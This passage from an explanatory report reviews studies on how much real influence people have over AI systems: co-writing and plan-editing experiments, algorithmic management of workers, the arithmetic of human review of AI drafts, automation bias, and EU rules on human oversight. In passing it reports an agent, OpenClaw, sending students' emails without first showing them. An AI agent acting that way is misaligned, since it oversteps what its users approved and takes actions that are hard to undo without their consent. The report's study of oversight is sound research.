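| Approval only | ChatGPT, with the student accepting or rejecting | ChatGPT, with the student accepting or rejecting |
| Student plans | Student | ChatGPT, with the student accepting or rejecting |
| Working together | Both | Both |

The researchers told the approval-only group not to add their own ideas. After the second story, this group was less satisfied with the writing process than the other two. Its average rating of how much flexibility the process gave students to achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 out of 7 without AI to 4.31 with it. The other groups showed no comparable fall. This rating was the experiment's closest measure of how much control students felt they had.

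Approving everything did not clearly save time. Total writing times, which students reported themselves, did not differ significantly between the designs.

The students also wrote essays about the experience afterwards, and an AI model classified 270 of the essays by theme. Approval-only students expressed less pride in their stories and less sense of partnership with the AI. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story." Because there were ten themes to compare, a strict test requires a p-value below 0.005. The difference in partnership met this threshold (p = 0.0025), but the difference in pride narrowly missed it (p = 0.0052). Students who planned the story and students who worked with ChatGPT throughout did not differ significantly on either theme, so having a creative role may matter more than its timing.

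The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the second-day ratings suggest. When Hosanagar and Ahn took account of each student's first-day ratings, the differences between the designs were no longer statistically significant.

Approval-only students may also have been unhappy because their stories were worse. Their quality ratings changed 0.43 points less favorably from the first day, on a seven-point scale, than those of students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind today's models, and a better model might remove this cause of dissatisfaction. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to persist because people want to exercise judgment and creative control, but an experiment with one old model can't test that.

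### Where the person comes in

The three designs differ in where they place the person. The woman booking a hotel in Lisbon could come in at any of five points, each with its own weakness:

| The person's role | What she might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Ask for a quiet hotel within her budget | She may forget to mention something |
| Planning | See that the agent will search only one district, and add another | Some problems appear only once the search starts |
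| Working alongside | Rule out streets as the results come in | She has to be there |
| Approving | Accept or reject the hotel the agent picked | She doesn't see what the agent discarded |
| Correcting afterwards | Cancel the booking | She may lose her deposit |

It is unclear how much felt control comes from setting the goal alone. Didion and colleagues found that intentional binding did not differ between general and specific instructions to a computer, but binding is a poor measure of how much control people feel. In Yang and colleagues' survey on household robots, people expected to feel more in control of a robot they had taught than of one programmed by its manufacturer. However, they were also told that they could take over the taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it did, and that the manufacturer's robot might start tasks without a command. Either detail could explain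 part of the difference.

People seem to feel more in control if they do some thinking before they see the AI's ideas. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three arguments alone. Their average ratings afterwards, out of 7, were:

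| Rating | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Ownership | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Confidence in their own creativity | 4.63 | 5.30 |

Among people who used AI from the start, confidence fell from its pre-task level of 5.09, while it hardly changed among the others. People who began alone also submitted arguments that overlapped less with the AI's, so their stronger sense of autonomy had some basis in fact. But they had to do more of the work themselves, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra work from that of when they started using AI.

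Another approach lets people correct the AI's assumptions before it produces anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a request for a picture, story or video into an editable diagram. If someone asks for a cat's party, the diagram might show that the AI has assumed a patio setting. The person can also answer the tool's questions or leave any of them to the AI.

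Eight of the researchers' colleagues tried the tool for half an hour. On a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant a stronger feeling, they gave it an average of 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. One participant felt no ownership of the final product because the tool had offered options to choose from at every step. The study had no comparison group, so the ratings are only a first indication.

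Answering an AI's questions can make people feel less in control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), 12 people reported less agency and control when the AI wrote their email replies from their answers to its questions than when they wrote their own prompts for the AI or replied without AI.

These results may differ because the designs differ in who decides what matters. A person who only answers questions can influence only what the AI asks about. If the hotel agent asks about breakfast and parking but not stairs, the woman who can't climb them may answer every question and still get the wrong room.

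### Plans people can edit

Many AI agents now show users a plan before starting work. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent lists its steps in plain language, and the user can change them before accepting the plan. The aim is for users to put in more effort at the start, so that the agent needs less help later and is more likely to succeed.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested this idea at Microsoft with 24 people who regularly used spreadsheets. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a personal budget and then a schedule, one with an ordinary Excel agent and the other with a version that planned first. The planning version asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven steps, which people could rewrite, reorder or run partway.

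Participants generally preferred the planning version and more often felt that the ordinary agent was steering them toward its own goals. Yet the finished spreadsheets were similar, and almost everyone was satisfied with both. Only 2 of the 24 participants edited the plan in the panel provided, though 14 praised the ability to do so. Including those who typed requests into the chat, 10 changed the first plan.

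Edits to the plan changed what the agent would do, so the plan was not a placebo control. It resembles the switch in the noise experiments, which could reassure people who never pressed it. Still, people who accept the first plan leave most of the choices to the agent. People may also have preferred planning partly because the researchers demonstrated the planning panel in their introduction but gave no equivalent demonstration for the ordinary agent.

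More advanced editing tools don't necessarily produce better plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), 13 people at a research laboratory corrected flawed plans for a team of AI agents. Their plans were slightly better with basic tools than with tools that could also split or merge steps automatically and rewrite selected parts. However, the automatic tools took less mental effort than editing by hand.

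### Stepping in while the AI works

Designers can also vary how much a machine does during a task. In the robot-arm experiment by Collier and colleagues, changes in the robot's share of the steering seemed to affect people's sense of control mainly in the middle of the range, and going from no help to a little help made less difference. A designer might be able to add some assistance without people minding much. But the researchers set the robot's share, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would feel more in control if they set it themselves.

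Being able to step in seems to make agents more pleasant to use. *DuetUI* (2025) describes a system in which a person and an agent shape the screen for a task together. Average satisfaction with the agent was 3.84, compared with 3.44 for a version without this feature, and people found the agent more predictable. One participant liked being able to correct mistakes immediately.

People are less happy when an agent keeps stopping to consult them. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, the agent that sent students' emails without showing them first. Users who described its work as useful had typically set limits before a task or reviewed the result afterwards. One user let the agent contact people under the rule that "nothing sends without a human."

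Users objected when the agent asked about steps they had already approved, or asked in a place where they couldn't respond. Of 1,914 posts about the work of supervising the agent, only 29.4% described it as meeting the user's main concern, compared with 67.7% of posts about how well it did the task. People who post about an agent on Reddit are not typical users, and frustration may prompt many of the posts about supervision.

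These findings are compatible if people like being able to interrupt an agent but dislike being interrupted by it. Actions that are hard to undo are an exception, since the students whose agent sent emails they hadn't seen overwhelmingly wanted it to ask first.

### Knowing the rules or helping to write them

Explanations alone may not help people who can't act on them. Participants in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) could find explanations of a recommendation algorithm frustrating for this reason. The same may be true at work. A warehouse worker who learns exactly how the software calculates her rank still has to meet its target, but if she and her colleagues help set the target, they may be able to lower it.

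In *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) summarize the PEROSH review of 39 studies and conclude that involving workers protects them more than transparency does. They add that transparency can still help maintain trust, motivation and job satisfaction, and can make decisions seem fairer, particularly on gig platforms.

There is little evidence for ranking participation above transparency. Bowdler and colleagues base their case for the benefits of both largely on the Nordic survey of union members, which questioned each worker only once. In that survey, autonomy and trust held up where employees had a lot of influence, but employers who listen to their staff may also pay better or set more reasonable targets, which could explain the result.

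There is nevertheless good reason to expect participation to matter more than transparency. Transparency increases workers' influence only when the information helps them get a different result. A courier who learns that refusing orders leads to fewer offers can choose more carefully which ones to refuse. But she can't change the rule, and knowing it may not help her at all if she needs every order to pay the rent. Workers who help write the rules might be able to stop the platform from penalizing refusals.

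Workers can also influence algorithmic control collectively, through unions and other representatives. Bowdler and colleagues cite research on Germany and Norway in which worker representatives negotiated limits on algorithmic control and protected workers' privacy and discretion. A union can negotiate on behalf of all the couriers who use an app, who have little bargaining power individually.

In *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being*, Zha, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 639 gig workers in three waves. Workers who were managed more by algorithms tended to have lower wellbeing, partly through reduced autonomy and more precarious work. Both indirect links were weaker among workers who saw unions as effective.

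This is consistent with the idea that unions protect gig workers, but does not prove it. The study measured what workers thought unions could achieve, not whether they belonged to one or had gained anything from it. Workers with safer jobs may also think better of unions. A stronger test would follow workers before and after a union negotiates limits on an app, and compare them with workers on a similar app without an agreement.

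Participation may also leave the main sources of stress in place. In the Nordic survey, the links with stress, workload and job insecurity remained even where employees had influence. Workers probably need a say in targets, staffing and job security, as well as in how the software displays their tasks.

### What involvement costs

Involving people can make the result worse when the AI is already right. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks. The researchers chose at random whether each person could edit the agent's plan, and whether they could check and change each action as the agent carried it out.

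In one task, the agent had to set weekday alarms and change Thursday's, and its original plan was correct. When people couldn't edit the plan, 89% to 95% of the results were right, depending on whether they could check the actions, compared with 75% to 82% when they could edit it. Across all six tasks, editing slightly reduced the average quality of the plans.

Involvement helped when the agent made a mistake that people could fix. In a currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step. Letting people edit the plan raised the share of correct results from zero to 10–13%. For a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary, and letting people check each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%.

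People often failed to recognize which plans needed fixing. When the plan for a television repair was flawed, no more than 10% of people in any group judged correctly whether to trust it. Being involved did not significantly change how much people trusted the agent overall.

Today's agents make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so people who step in have fewer errors to fix and more chances to make correct work worse. This matters most for tasks with a clear right answer. Even a better agent can't know that someone hates early flights unless that person says so or the agent has seen it in their earlier bookings.

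Keeping people involved can also make tasks take longer. People spent an average of 10.4 minutes on a task with the planning version of the Excel agent, compared with 8.8 with the ordinary one. People who had to write their own arguments before using GPT-4 took about 12 minutes, compared with just under 10 for those who used it from the start. A couple of extra minutes matters little for a budget someone will use all year, but it adds up for a person who delegates dozens of small tasks a day.

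The mental effort may be a bigger problem. In the experiment by He and colleagues, planning with the agent made the tasks more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, where sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, people became tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them, while their trust in the AI-assisted tools grew. People may therefore become less attentive over time when a design requires constant attention.

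Some people don't want to be involved. One participant in the Excel experiment said of planning with the agent, "I might as well just do that myself." People with type 1 diabetes who feel "on holiday" with an automated insulin system would lose much of that relief if they had to approve every dose. Workers could even feel more controlled if their employer forced them to take part in a task they would gladly hand over.

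A sensible compromise is to let people choose how involved to be, but require a check before actions that are hard to undo. Someone could plan a honeymoon step by step with an agent and let it renew a parking permit without asking. This would suit people who delegate by choice, but it would not help a warehouse worker whose employer controls the settings.

### Few studies measure both felt control and influence

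To tell whether a design gives people more influence or only makes them feel more in control, researchers have to measure both. Five of the experiments on AI tools show how uneven the measurements are:

| Experiment | Measure of felt control | Measure of the effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosanagar and Ahn | Flexibility of the process | Quality and variety of the stories |
| Qin and colleagues | Autonomy | Number of ideas and overlap with the AI's |
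| Kumar and colleagues | Whether the tool steered people | Contents of the spreadsheets |
| Wang and Pushkarna | Agency and control | None |
| He and colleagues | None | Quality of plans and share of correct results |

None of the five studies measured wellbeing beyond the task. Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure only how much agency people felt, reasoning that the feeling does not reliably match what a person contributed. That is a reason to measure people's influence separately rather than infer it from their ratings.

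Even the three experiments with entries in both columns measured real influence only indirectly, by comparing the results of different designs instead of changing one person's input. The two versions of the Excel agent produced similar spreadsheets on average, but each person's answers may still have determined which expenses their budget covered.

Researchers could check whether people's sense of control is justified by running the agent again with one answer changed. Suppose someone making a budget tells the agent that they have no debts. The researchers could run the same request 50 times with that answer and 50 times with the opposite one, then compare how often the budget includes debt payments. They could also ask the person how much control they felt over the budget and compare that with the answer's effect.

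## When does a human's final say amount to real influence?

A final say is the formal power to approve, reject or override what an AI system proposes. It gives people real influence over the result only if they can recognize a bad proposal and are free to reject it. Studies suggest that reviewers often miss errors and sometimes overturn decisions that were right. Reviewing can also be less satisfying than taking part in the work. Students who could only approve or reject ChatGPT's work were less satisfied than those who helped write it, and many people who oversee AI at work have the same limited role. European law still relies heavily on human review, although the EU has postponed some of the rules and most member states are late with others.

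### What a reviewer needs

Consider again the claims handler whose employer installs an AI system to draft decisions on insurance claims. She can reject any draft, but she needs five things to use that power well:

| What she needs | How it could be missing |
|---|---|
| Information | She sees the advice to refuse a claim, but not the doctor's letter that the system misread |
| Time | She has 90 seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read |
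| Competence | She can't tell a sound reason for refusal from one that only sounds plausible |
| Authority | Her rejection goes to a manager, who usually restores the draft |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Her bonus depends on speed, and rejecting a draft takes longer than approving it |

Having four of the five may not be enough. An expert with full authority can still do little in 90 seconds.

Official policies cover only part of this list. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm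 works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two further tests. The "tracking" test requires the system's behavior to respond to people's reasons. The "tracing" test requires an identifiable person who is responsible for what the system did, and who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who signs for a system without understanding it or being able to change it fails the tracing test.

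### Ten changed decisions, one extra error

Suppose the claims handler reviews 300 drafts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 96 seconds, and 15 of them are wrong. Each draft either pays or refuses a claim, so overturning a wrong draft makes it right and overturning a correct one makes it wrong. She catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct drafts:

errors caught = 0.30 × 15 = 4.5

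correct drafts overturned = 0.02 × 285 = 5.7

outcomes changed = 4.5 + 5.7 = 10.2

errors after review = 15 − 4.5 + 5.7 = 16.2

On average, she changes about 10 outcomes a shift, which raises the number of errors from 15 to about 16. She rarely overturns a correct draft, but correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so more than half of her changes are mistakes.

Whether her review helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and r the share of correct drafts she overturns, review reduces errors only when:

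c × e > r × (1 − e)

With her figures, her review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or 6.25%. The system in the example is wrong 5% of the time, so she makes the results slightly worse. If it were wrong 20% of the time, she would reduce the errors from 60 to about 47. A reviewer who reduced errors when the company bought the system could therefore start to increase them after an upgrade makes the system more accurate, even if she works the same way as before.

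Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. If the handler mostly catches wrongful refusals to sick people, and her own mistakes are mostly payments on small invalid claims, her review may be worthwhile even though it adds errors overall.

Influence and accuracy are also separate. In any single file, the handler's influence is as large as it can be, because the company does whatever she decides. Over the whole shift, her review changes 3.4% of the outcomes compared with accepting every draft. Other reviewers could change about as many outcomes with very different results:

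| Reviewer | Outcomes changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 15 |
| The claims handler | About 10 | About 16 |
| Overturns 10 drafts at random | 10 | 24 |
| Overturns 10 drafts, all of them wrong | 10 | 5 |

How much control she feels is a third quantity, and the other two don't determine it. She might feel in charge of all 300 decisions because she opened every file, or feel that she was only pushing a button because she approved 290 of them. Green cites evidence that decision-makers unknowingly give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasizes, so a judge could feel fully in control of a sentence that a risk score helped to determine.

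*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. An employer checking whether review works needs both measures, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score for catching errors.

How often reviewers agree with the system is a poor measure of their influence. Under some of the guidance Green examined, a decision should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But a flawless reviewer in the example would agree with 95% of the drafts, and the claims handler agrees with 96.6%. The agreement rate would identify someone who approves everything, but would hardly distinguish the handler from a perfect reviewer.

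### How reviewers behave

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Green concludes that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably oversee algorithms. In one case he cites, London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

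American judges have tended to err in the other direction, often overriding an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. These judges had a lot of influence, but it didn't make the decisions fairer. In a more encouraging case that Green mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

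In some experiments, people also defer less than the term "automation bias" might suggest. *What is Human in Judgment?* compared West Point with the general public and found that the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. However, the experiment could not detect cases where people miss a problem because the system does not flag it.

Expertise seems to protect against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs, and three other studies that tested experts this way found only weak signs of it. Green's conclusion may therefore be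 too pessimistic about professionals who know the work and care about the result. But expertise doesn't protect people completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

A little extra effort can discourage people from disagreeing with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude toward AI. This is a reason for caution about requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, as some agencies do. The requirement could prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice.

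How much extra time would help is less clear. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, earlier studies of time pressure have had mixed results, and the effect may depend on the task. How hard the output is to check may also matter. For example, another five minutes with the draft won't help the claims handler if she can't see the doctor's letter.

A reviewer probably needs evidence she can check independently more than she needs the AI's argument for its own answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

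Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces deference, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people prefer and trust designs that don't require this. An employer who picks the design reviewers like best could therefore end up with the one that makes them defer more. However, people reported more autonomy when they had to write their own health arguments before using GPT-4. Thinking first may be more rewarding when people are creating something than when they are checking a long series of decisions.

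Better AI also makes the reviewer's job harder. Green points out that organizations adopt algorithms because they outperform people at a task, then ask those same people to check the algorithm's work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise finds that it is hard to give meaningful help to people judging an AI system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." As errors become rarer, reviewers get less practice at recognizing them and have to be right more often when they disagree with the AI.

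### Blame without control

A person with the final say may be blamed for a decision they had little chance of improving. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyzed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame when the whole system fails.

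Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The officers in Detroit had some control, since they could have investigated further before making an arrest. Green accepts this, but argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to deploy the system. The claims handler has a stronger excuse. She misses more than ten errors in a typical shift, and if one leads to a lawsuit, the insurer can point to her approval, even though it gave her only 96 seconds to check the file.

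Being responsible for a decision without real control over it is probably stressful, but there is little direct evidence. The parents who felt worse for deciding to withdraw life support themselves had real control over the decision, and the robotaxi user who feared blame for a crash would have had it too. Their reactions suggest that responsibility can be painful, but not that lacking control makes it worse.

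Under the demand-control model, having to answer for mistakes could make the harm worse, if it counts as a demand and the reviewer has little say over how to meet it. To test this, researchers could give reviewers the same files and amount of time, tell a random half that they will personally answer for any errors, and compare the two groups' stress. They should also compare accuracy, because accountability may make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias.

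### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

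The word "solely" creates a loophole. Green argues that if the article is read literally, it no longer applies once a person signs off on the decision, which gives organizations a reason to add a superficial check. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by advising that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture."

Article 22 may also become weaker. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) both describe the proposal as a move away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed on its negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states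 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could begin only after the European Parliament agreed on its own. The existing article applies until the institutions adopt a new one.

The EU AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, worker management and education. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what the claims handler needs, but they don't set a minimum time for each decision.

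These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes problems in implementing the rules to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also relaxes employers' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, requiring them only to take measures to support that understanding.

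The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive gives these workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. It also protects the people who oversee these systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including when they disagree with a system's decision.

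Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws by December 1 (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). About half of the other 24 countries were still debating legislation. The fourth country to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so many of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps can't yet use these rights against a platform.

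### The case for keeping a formal say

Green's main objection is that human oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe. An ineffective reviewer is worse than none if a government agency could adopt an unreliable system only because it promised human review. But if the agency would have adopted the system anyway, removing the reviewer would leave people with nobody who could correct a mistake.

A formal say also makes appeals possible, and appeals can direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose the insurer applies all 300 drafts automatically and the claims handler reviews only those that customers appeal. If customers appeal 30 decisions, including 10 of the 15 wrong ones, and her accuracy is unchanged, she catches 3 errors and wrongly overturns 0.4 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions falls from 15 to 12.4, whereas reviewing every draft raised it to 16.2.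 She would also have 16 minutes for each file instead of 96 seconds, which might help her catch more errors.

Appeals have limits, however. People have little reason to appeal a payment they should not have received, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. Those who do ask may already have suffered harm by the time they get an answer. For example, couriers who lose their accounts may have to go without income while they wait.

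Another argument for human review is that it respects people's dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. A human reviewer can listen and consider circumstances the system's designers didn't anticipate. People may value this even if the decision stays the same, as they did in the experiment where they gave their opinion after the experimenter had set their goal. But the argument works only if somebody considers the case. If a reviewer just clicks "approve," the applicant may believe a person listened when nobody did, which makes the review much like a placebo control.

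A weak final say can also be strengthened, which may be easier than creating a new right. Green suggests that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. An employer could collect similar evidence by mixing files with known answers into the claims handler's work and measuring how often she misses errors and how often she overturns correct drafts. If she still overturned 2% of correct drafts, she would have to catch more than 38% of the errors for her review to reduce the total. With fewer files and better information, she might catch 60%, which would cut the total from 15 to about 12.
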